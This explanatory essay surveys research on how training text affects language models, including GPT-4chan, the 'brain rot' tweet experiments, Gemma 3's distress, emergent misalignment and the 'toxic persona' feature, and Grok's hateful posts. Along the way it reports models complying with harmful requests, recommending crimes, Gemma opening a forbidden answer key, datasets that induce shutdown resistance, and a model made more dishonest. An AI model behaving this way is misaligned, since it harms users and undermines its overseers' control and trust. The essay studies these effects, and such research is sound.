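In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. He called the result GPT-4chan. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the training data contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher then used bots running the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days.

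Most of the argument that followed was about ethics, but Kilcher also ran the model through a standard set of benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and he described it as more truthful. As The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, explains, the scores don't show this. All three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve by losing some misconceptions and answering more randomly. Fine-tuning on random strings might have raised the score further. On the version where models write their own answers, a true but irrelevant reply counts as truthful.

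The bots' posts show that a model trained on abuse can imitate it convincingly on the forum it came from. To learn whether the training changed the model's general disposition, Kilcher would have needed to test it on prompts unrelated to 4chan and compare it with a model trained on a calmer forum.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful experiment on politics. They further pretrained GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then measured each model's responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people between −10 and 10 on social and economic axes.

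The partisan corpora generally moved the models in the expected direction, but usually not far. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.64. The exception was left-leaning Reddit text, which moved the score from 2.97 to −3.03. Larger corpora and more training passes did not push the model towards either extreme.

Feng and colleagues had used a classifier to remove hateful posts before training, so abuse can explain little of this. The politics of an angry forum will therefore probably change a model trained on it, whether or not the anger also has an effect. The researchers also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. Overall accuracy on one version of the task stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%, but performance varied with the group targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning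 news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, they scored 86.2 and 86.9, respectively.

### The "brain rot" experiment

The best-known study of this kind is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* by Xing, Hong and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025 and was later revised. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people, and the researchers asked whether something similar happens to models. They started from four finished assistants: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B.

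From a collection of a million public Twitter posts, they built two kinds of junk corpus, each with its own control.

- M1 selects by engagement and length. Junk posts are under 30 tokens long and have more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Control posts are over 100 tokens long and have 500 or fewer.
- M2 selects by style and subject. GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts, marking as junk those with clickbait, conspiracy theories, unsupported claims or boasts about an enviable life. Control posts had to be accurate and thoughtful. The labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

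Each corpus had about 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because the posts had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. They also fine-tuned the original models on the same examples, which makes the scores from before and after training on the posts comparable.

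The tests included ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the models answered step by step, and RULER, which measures how well a model finds information in a long text. To test whether the models would comply with harmful instructions, the researchers used a list of them called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the danger of each reply, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to a maximum of 100. They measured personality with TRAIT, the multiple-choice test described earlier.

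These are the results for Llama 3 8B as the share of M1 junk rises, from the full table in the paper's appendix:

| Test | Before | 0% junk (control) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Retrieval (RULER) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmful compliance (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
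| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Reasoning falls with every increase in junk. Harmful compliance behaves differently, jumping by 20 points between 20% and 50% junk and then staying flat.

The psychopathy scores didn't rise steadily with the share of junk posts. Training on control text alone raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7, slightly more than half of the total rise to 75.7. Replacing half the control posts with junk lowered it to 29.4, and the large increase came only at 80% junk. Each TRAIT question offers two answers high in a trait and two low in it, so a model answering at random would score about 50. Confusion may therefore explain some of the rise to 39.7, but it can't explain a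 score of 75.7.

M2 junk had less effect. Reasoning scores stayed between 76.6 and 77.6 at every dose up to 80% and dropped to 67.7 only when all the posts were junk. The psychopathy score was 25.8 with the M2 control, 9.3 at 80% junk and 46.1 at 100%, so a model trained mostly on sensational posts scored well below one trained on none.

### How much of this is noise?

The paper's main text and appendix give different scores for the same M1 series. At 20% junk, harmful compliance is 91.6 in the main text and 68.6 in the appendix. At 50% junk, psychopathy is 57.2 in the main text and 29.4 in the appendix. If the two sets come from separate training runs, chance can move these scores by more than 20 points, about as much as the whole difference between pure junk and pure control on AdvBench. In both sets, reasoning and retrieval scores fall as the share of junk rises, so the findings about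 ability are much firmer than those about character.

The other models also make the personality finding look fragile. The next table compares M1 control text with M1 junk:

| Model | Reasoning, control | Reasoning, junk | Harmful compliance, control | Harmful compliance, junk | Psychopathy, before | Psychopathy, control | Psychopathy, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
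| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Only Llama showed a dramatic rise in its psychopathy score, although Fortune (2025) named both Llama and Qwen when it reported that junk brought out models' "darkest traits". Training on viral tweets lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 21.5 to 2.1, and training on the control tweets lowered it slightly more.

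Xing and colleagues combine the four models' results using Hedges' g, and call an effect above 0.3 non-trivial. For psychopathy, the scores in the table give a g of about 0.35. With four models in each group, the standard error of g is about 0.7, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −1 to 1.7. Comparing each model only with its own control is more sensitive, but still leaves the effect uncertain. The average rise is 11.5 points with a standard error of 8.3, and Llama accounts for 36 of the 46 points gained across the four models.

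Dividing by the spread among models is also somewhat arbitrary. A model with half a billion parameters is much worse at science questions than one with 7 billion. That gap inflates the spread and shrinks g, so the same loss of accuracy would give a larger g in four models of similar ability. A more informative result is that reasoning got worse in all four models, by between 4 and 15 points. Psychopathy scores also rose in all four, though in two of them by about one point. Two of the four models are from the Qwen2.5 family, so they are not quite four independent cases.

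In a later test of the larger Llama 3 70B without step-by-step reasoning, its ARC-Challenge score fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on junk. The baseline was the original model rather than a control, so some of the drop may come from the extra training itself.

### What the control text did

Further training on almost anything can weaken an assistant's refusals, because it changes weights that post-training had adjusted. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper, describes an example that involved no social media posts. Researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. When they then asked the model for hate speech, its replies were more toxic on average than before, and its worst replies were also more toxic.

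Xing and colleagues included controls because they knew about this problem. In the revised paper they added two more, the cleaned web corpus C4 and a random sample of tweets, each with the same number of tokens as the junk. The table shows how these two controls affected Llama 3 8B.

| Text used for further training | Reasoning | Retrieval | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
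| M1 control | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| M1 junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary web pages raised harmful compliance by 14 points, about half as much as pure junk did, and random tweets raised it by 22. Random tweets therefore account for 15 of the 21 points between the M1 control and M1 junk, and selecting short, popular tweets added about 6. The M1 control made junk look unusually bad by comparison because the control was itself rather odd text. Only 1.3% of the posts in the collection were longer than 100 tokens, and 14% of the control posts were exact duplicates.

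The paper gives no personality scores for C4 or the random tweets, so it is unclear whether a million tokens of encyclopedia entries and shopping pages would also have pushed Llama's psychopathy score to 40.

The size of the damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, so experiments with the same tweets could find very small or very large effects. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap in retrieval between junk and control shrank from 19 points to 4, although the model also did not learn to predict the tweets as well. At ten times the usual rate, even the control text cut the retrieval score to 40.

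### Short, popular, sensational or hostile?

M1 junk differs from its control in length as well as popularity, and length alone could do a lot of harm. A model trained on texts that all end within 30 tokens learns to stop early, but long, methodical answers do better on the reasoning test. When Xing and colleagues examined the junk-trained Llama's wrong answers, they found that it had mostly named an option without reasoning first, which they call thought-skipping.

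To separate the two factors, they trained models on posts selected by length alone or by popularity alone. The numbers are the differences between junk and control, in points:

| Selected by | Loss of reasoning | Loss of retrieval | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popularity alone | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| Both (M1) | 17.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 |

Surprisingly, popularity affected reasoning more than length did, and Xing and colleagues do not claim to know why. Consistent with this, the model trained on short posts skipped reasoning in 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% for the model trained on short, popular posts. But choosing short posts increased harmful compliance more than four times as much as choosing popular ones. It also increased harmful compliance more than choosing posts that were both short and popular, which is hard to explain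 unless the results are very noisy. On this evidence, much of the apparent moral decline may be a side effect of training on very short texts.

The M2 comparison has the same problem, because the posts that GPT-4o-mini marked as good were usually longer. The model's instructions listed "extremely brief content" that lacks context as a sign of junk.

Neither definition selects for hostility. A joke about a cat can get thousands of likes, and a clickbait headline about a miracle diet need not insult anyone. Xing and colleagues later measured the hostility of their corpora by running classifiers, which give scores from 0 to 1, on 5,000 posts from each.

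| Average score | M1 control | M1 junk | M2 control | M2 junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| Insults | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Anger | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.254 | 0.199 |

Both junk corpora were somewhat more toxic than their controls, but neither was hostile in the way /pol/ is. The two junk corpora were about equally toxic, and the gap between junk and control was larger for M2. If hostility were driving the personality scores, M2 junk should have worsened them at least as much as M1 junk did. In Llama, M1 junk raised all three dark traits and lowered agreeableness. M2 junk raised psychopathy by 20 points over its control, but it slightly lowered narcissism and Machiavellianism and raised agreeableness from 70.6 to 82.0.

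Negative sentiment fits that contrast better, since it was higher in M1 junk than in the control and lower in M2 junk. Gloomy or complaining posts might therefore matter more than insulting ones. But two corpora are far too few to test the idea, and Xing and colleagues call these properties only potential explanations. A proper test of hostility would compare posts that were matched for length, popularity and subject but differed in how they treat people. It would also score the tone of replies to ordinary requests, which none of the tests in this experiment did.

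### Attempts to repair the models

Xing and colleagues describe the damage as persistent, based on several attempts to undo it in the Llama model trained on pure M1 junk. In one attempt, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. This reduced thought-skipping, but the model made more mistakes than before. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, thought-skipping returned almost to its normal rate after six rounds. That shows the model could still write out its reasoning when prompted to, although GPT-4o-mini was also correcting its facts and logic.

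The researchers then raised the number of Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000 in one series, and in another continued pretraining on up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts before the instruction tuning. The Alpaca examples helped more. The table shows how many points Llama remained from its original scores. The last column gives the gap for the model trained on control posts, which received no repair training.

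| Test | Junk, before repair | Junk, after the best repair | Control, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Retrieval | 22.9 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Harmful compliance | 27.4 | 17.4 | 6.6 |

Retrieval recovered more than half of its loss, while reasoning hardly recovered at all. Another comparison supports the idea that the loss of reasoning is more than a formatting problem. Before any instruction tuning, the junk model scored 5.2 points below the control on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning. After tuning, the gap was 7.1 points. The same tuning cut the retrieval gap from 51 points to 19.

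But the remaining gaps of 17.3, 9 and 17.4 points are relative to the original model. The durability test set out earlier requires a comparison with a control model trained on the same 50,000 examples. Since the control posts also did some harm, the gap caused by the junk posts is probably smaller. The repair results also omit the dark traits, so they don't show whether the rise in psychopathy would have lasted.

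Training on 50,000 Alpaca examples is probably a poor stand-in for a developer's post-training. The examples total about 6 million tokens, which is 4.8 times the size of the junk corpus, but Olmo 3's post-training used more than seven thousand times as many tokens as Alpaca contains. Alpaca's answers, which an older OpenAI model wrote, are mostly short and seldom reason step by step, so they are poorly suited to restoring reasoning in a model that has stopped doing it. They also contain few refusals, and the original Llama's score of 61.4 on harmful compliance suggests that Alpaca had already weakened the model's refusals before it was trained on any tweets. The Alpaca repair also used only SFT, whereas DPO reduced toxicity much more than SFT did in the 4chan experiment.

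Tuning on Alpaca resembles what a small company might do after updating an open model on fresh web text, so the result is a good reason for such a company to check the model again before using it. It is much weaker evidence about models from a laboratory that pretrains on the same tweets and then runs its full post-training.

### Partisan, profane and abusive text

Other researchers have used text closer to hostile. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on tweets by committed Republicans and another on tweets by committed Democrats. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) puts each party's corpus at 4.7 million tweets. Jiang's team prompted the models for opinions on 30 public figures and social groups, and compared the answers with a national survey. The models' answers matched those of each party's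 supporters far better than several simpler methods did. Each model gave unfavorable answers about the other party's politicians, and the Republican model was more negative overall.

The design treats the model as a stand-in for a community, so the goal was faithful imitation. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) is closer to the question here because it examines how models write about "us" and "them" after training on partisan tweets. Warmth towards the ingroup and hostility towards the outgroup both increased, but hostility increased more. Sentences about the outgroup became almost seven times as likely to be negative as sentences about the ingroup.

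The researchers then removed half of the sentences that were negative about the outgroup, or half of those that were positive about the ingroup, and trained again. This reduced the bias only slightly. It is one of the few results on how the amount of hostile text specifically affects a model, and it suggests that filtering out half of the hostile text may bring much less than half the benefit of removing all of it. But the remaining tweets were heavily partisan and came at the end of training, so the same filter might do more in a web corpus where only a few pages in a thousand are hostile.

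Some forum experiments, which used example answers instead of raw posts, suggest that a model can pick up bad behaviour from text that is merely crude. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a GPT model fine-tuned on harmless answers full of toilet humour occasionally gave dangerous replies, such as advising a user to mix household cleaning products. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a broad decline in behaviour after fine-tuning on swearing. It also reports that AI graders marked down profane answers even when told to judge only the content. Experiments that train a model to be rude and then have another model grade its ethics may therefore overstate how unethical it has become.

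For *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers took 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and kept only those that were both persuasive and toxic. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave them an average harassment score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained Qwen2 7B, a base model, to write such replies. In some runs, each training example came with an instruction to be mean or harassing, which the researchers left out when they tested the model. Four of the five instructions they tried reduced harassment in the test compared with an existing method.

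A likely reason is that the instruction already explains the abuse, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. This fits the finding by Sam and colleagues that tagging harmful text during pretraining helped models distinguish it from safe text. The test still used replies to forum posts, so it doesn't show whether the untreated model would have been rude when asked about something unrelated, such as a recipe. Ordinary web pages often contain a weak label, such as the forum's name or a quarrel earlier on the page. That may be one reason hostile pages in pretraining affect a model's behavior in other contexts less than the same replies would in a set of example conversations.

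## Evidence from released models

Most companies don't publish the text they pretrain on, so when a released model behaves oddly, outside researchers have to infer the cause from the model itself. If the developer has released both the base model and the assistant, researchers can compare the two to see whether the behavior appeared during pretraining or later. They can also look inside the model for features that accompany the behavior, then search web text for pages that activate those features.

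Neither method changes what the model was trained on, so the results can connect a trait with a stage of training or a kind of text, but they can't establish that the text caused it. Even a company with all its own data may have to rely on inference. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. This counted against the idea that reinforcement learning had caused the blackmail, but the link between the blackmail and science fiction was still a hypothesis.

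### Gemma's distress

Google's Gemma 3 sometimes apologizes, insults itself and eventually produces gibberish when a user keeps rejecting its answers. In one conversation about an impossible number puzzle, the 27-billion-parameter version wrote "I give up" and added 32 crying emojis.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested how often nine models from seven families express negative emotion. They gave the models impossible puzzles, simple factual questions and ordinary requests from real chat logs, then rejected every answer as wrong, up to seven times. They collected 4,000 responses per model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative quotation in each response and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (complete breakdown). The researchers counted a score of 5 or more as high frustration. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its scores were within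 one point of Claude's.

Over 70% of the longest conversations with Gemma 27B showed high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The judge made some mistakes, such as giving a 5 to an OLMo answer about font settings, apparently because it contained the phrase "unbearable text mode". But these errors were too rare to account for Gemma's results.

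The rejections were necessary for the escalation. When the user just wrote "Continue" or "Okay", Gemma's average frustration score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7. When the researchers kept the rejections but hid Gemma's own earlier answers, about 14% of its puzzle answers showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the full conversations. Some of the escalation is therefore probably Gemma continuing in the style of its earlier answers.

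Gemma's responses express distress rather than hostility, since they mostly contain self-blame. A separate test used another model to try to provoke four emotions in open conversation. Gemma scored highest for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. The study is useful here mainly because it compares the same emotional behaviour before and after post-training.

### Comparing base models with assistants

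To compare base and assistant models fairly, Soligo and colleagues gave each model the beginning of an answer and measured how it continued, because base models have not learned to take turns in a chat. They took 20 Gemma responses that expressed high frustration and cut them off just before the first emotional word. They also made a second, shorter opening from each of the ten responses to number puzzles by cutting it off after 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral. Claude paraphrased the openings to make them sound less like Gemma. Base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations per opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

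The three base models behaved similarly. On the puzzles, none scored above 1.5 on average. On the text questions, 14% of OLMo's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. Post-training then raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, the Gemma assistant showed high frustration 6% of the time and its base model 2%, while the Qwen and OLMo assistants never did.

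OLMo's base model gave the most frustrated continuations on text questions, but the finished model was one of the calm assistants. Pretraining may have contributed to how the finished models behaved, but it didn't determine how they ranked.

The puzzle results come from only ten conversations, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also paraphrased only the final answer in each, leaving earlier turns in the Gemma assistant's own words. That may have made it easier for the Gemma assistant to continue in the same manner. But the gap between the assistants also appeared in ordinary conversations, where each model saw only its own answers.

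The similarity between the three families' base models also doesn't show that pretraining text has no effect. All three families learned from large amounts of web text, which is full of people despairing at their own failures. As with Gerbner's television viewers, there is no unexposed group for comparison, so the base models may be similar just because their exposure was similar.

Other work suggests that base models are already capable of such outbursts. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered base models and assistants along a direction associated with pain and had them complete the words "I feel". At moderate steering strengths, the models produced streams of self-abuse, such as "I am a failure". Base models in particular sometimes switched to abusing the reader, with phrases such as "you are a liar". Because it took steering to produce this text, it is evidence that the models can write this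 way, but not that they tend to.

### Calming Gemma down

Soligo and colleagues then tried to remove Gemma's distress. Adding reassurance to the prompt helped but left 10.5% of responses highly frustrated. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm answers didn't help, and using answers in the style of an enthusiastic teacher made it slightly worse. These models wrote much longer answers, which gave them more opportunities to express emotion.

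DPO worked far better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated answers to number puzzles with calm answers to the same questions and trained the model on each pair once. Nearly nine in ten of the frustrated answers scored only 3 or 4. The average share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. For comparison, Olmo Hybrid's developers used about a thousand times as many pairs for DPO.

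The ease of the repair doesn't show where the distress came from, since 280 pairs might work equally well on a trait from pretraining. It also doesn't show whether DPO changed more than the wording. DPO can stop a model from using toxic directions without erasing them from its weights, so the researchers also looked for signs of emotion inside Gemma.

They first repeated DPO while training only some of the model's 62 layers. Training only layers 40 onwards had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all 62. DPO therefore seems to depend on changes in the middle of the network, well before the last layers turn activations into words.

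They then measured how strongly the middle-layer activations favoured about 1,200 tokens for emotions such as anger and sadness, compared with ordinary chats. The original Gemma and the DPO-trained version processed the same frustrated conversation, so differences in their own writing couldn't affect the result. In the original model, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. After DPO, neither anger nor sadness rose above 0.2 at any point in the conversation.

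This is good evidence that the change wasn't confined to the output. But the measure is built from emotional words, which DPO had trained the model to avoid, so it could have missed a cause with no clear connection to such words. In another test, the researchers started the treated model near the end of an extremely distressed answer, and 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same share as the base model's. DPO had made Gemma much less likely to start giving distressed answers but hadn't taught it to recover from them.

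In a follow-up on the same model, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the distress affects what Gemma does. After seven rejections, Gemma broke rules in 65% of trials, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all the increase came from Gemma opening an answer key it had been told not to read. Probes for frustration and desperation predicted rule-breaking, but steering the model towards desperation did not increase it.

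Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems and on examples of finding and fixing errors. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models identical conversations in which a user had rejected the original's answers. When the training solutions were written in a neutral tone, the fine-tuned model broke rules less often than the original, at 48% of the time, and its probe readings for frustration were lower. But its rule-breaking fell by about as much after neutral conversations, so the training seems to have improved Gemma's behaviour in general without making it less sensitive to rejection.

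### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Bad advice about cars doesn't teach a model to recommend robbery, so the researchers looked for something already in the model that the fine-tuning had strengthened.

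They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable parts. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and tries to rebuild a layer's activations at each token, x, from a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and each a is the strength of one direction, or feature, at that token. OpenAI's dictionary had 2.1 million features, but only 64 could be active at a time. This limit encourages each feature to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

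Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text. They then compared each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that increased most. They steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly affected misbehaviour.

The most powerful feature was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. How much the feature increased also distinguished all the misaligned models they compared from all the aligned ones. It increased when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misbehaviour appeared only at higher shares, such as 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

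The web passages that activated the feature most were mainly quotations from morally questionable people. In one, captured German airmen laugh about attacks they had flown in the Second World War. Another, from an article about awards for sexist remarks, quotes a slogan making light of rape. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, and one to scathing reviews.

The article about the awards quotes the remarks to condemn them, so it is closer to what Mendu and colleagues call a topical page than to a toxic one. If such pages helped form the feature, removing abusive pages from a corpus would leave in some of the text that formed it. However, these examples came from a public web corpus, not from GPT-4o's pretraining data.

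Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the character was already in the model. Fine-tuning on examples written by a misbehaving model might pass on that model's style, but a reward is just a number and contains no text to imitate. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers still made it broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

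The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including some who give bad advice. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters because they make the training examples easier to predict, and the model also picks up the rest of their behaviour. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has compared GPT-4o with a copy pretrained on less toxic text. The study therefore doesn't show how much such text it takes to form the feature, or whether having half as much would weaken it.

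The effect was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on a similar number of correct health answers reduced the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Harmful fine-tuning seems to blur a model's characters as well as making it favour villainous ones. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, and its answers as the same person became less consistent. Training on secure code also raised the share of extreme answers, to 48%. These results are another reason to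 be careful with personality questionnaires. A model may score high on a dark trait because it has lost the ability to give moderate answers.

### From features back to web pages

In August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* continued the search for the origins of these features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. As in GPT-4o, a few features had large effects. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one of them made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

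They then ran a million web pages from Olmo 3's training data through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly each activated 23 of the features. The top pages included fan descriptions of villains, stories about domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking opinion pieces on many subjects.

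This result doesn't show that Gemma learned about villains from the fan pages, because a feature that represents villains will respond to pages about them regardless of where the model learned the concept. The same pages might still have ranked highest if Gemma had learned it entirely from novels. The developers of the four models also haven't published their pretraining data, so outsiders don't know whether it included these pages.

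The researchers therefore tested whether the pages could cause misbehaviour. They took pages that strongly activated one feature in each of three models, paired each page with a question, written by a language model, that it might answer, and kept the 1,000 pairs that scored highest for misalignment. In one version, GPT-4o-mini tidied the pages but preserved their content and tone. In the other, it used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table gives the results for the two Gemma models at the same learning rate, and for harmful medical advice, which used 5,400 examples. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

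| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 27.5% | 7.1% | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Tidied human-written pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic dialogues from the same pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. At lower learning rates the models remained more coherent, but hardly any of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic dialogues caused more misalignment and much less incoherence. Dialogues made from pages that activated Gemma 3's feature misaligned Gemma 2 as well as Gemma 3.

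The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table, because incoherent answers couldn't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, Gemma 2's misalignment rate was 8.6% after training on the human-written pages and 7.5% after training on the dialogues. For Gemma 3, the rates were 6.7% and 11.5%. But tidied pages chosen at random had about the same effect as the tidied villain pages, so the misalignment after training on human text probably had little to do with villains.

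The subject of the dialogues did matter. Dialogues based on random pages produced misalignment rates of about 4% in both Gemma models, compared with 6.3% and 10.4% for dialogues based on the selected pages. Across the models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Some of the effect therefore came from the pages' content and some from having a language model write the dialogues.

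Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human text, such as real insecure code and wrong mathematics answers. Once they excluded models that had become too incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature barely activated. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human answers before training, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned. Training on text that differs greatly from a model's usual output may damage the model in ways that look like bad character. The experiments on social media posts may have the same problem.

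These results make it unlikely that a few angry web pages in a fine-tuning set will make an assistant malicious, but they are much weaker evidence about pretraining. An assistant trained to reproduce a blog post as its answer learns something different from a new network trained on that post among billions of others. Training on the raw pages strengthened the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages did affect the models internally. The researchers suggest that pretraining forms the character and that the synthetic dialogues attach it to the assistant's role. They could not afford to test this, which would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

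### Innocent-looking causes

A model can acquire a trait from training data that doesn't resemble the trait, so searching for web pages that do can miss the cause. Emergent misalignment is one example. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,575 more, found by an automated search. Each is a fine-tuning dataset of about 150 questions and answers that looks ordinary but produces an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm.

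Machine learning researchers who examined 64 of the datasets correctly predicted a behaviour the data caused 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Because the search targeted surprising datasets, these figures don't show how often ordinary data has such effects. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case from practice, in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

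An outsider trying to explain that dishonesty could have found plenty of web pages about liars. Those pages would have activated the right features, but it would still have been wrong to conclude that they caused the dishonesty.

### Grok's hateful posts

When a released model produces hostile text, the cause may not be in its training data. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Training on hateful posts was a plausible explanation, and xAI's first statement also suggested that the problem lay in the model. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI said it was "training only truth-seeking" and that users' feedback helped it update the model.

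A few days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said a software update late on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said the problem was "independent of the underlying language model" (iHeart, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

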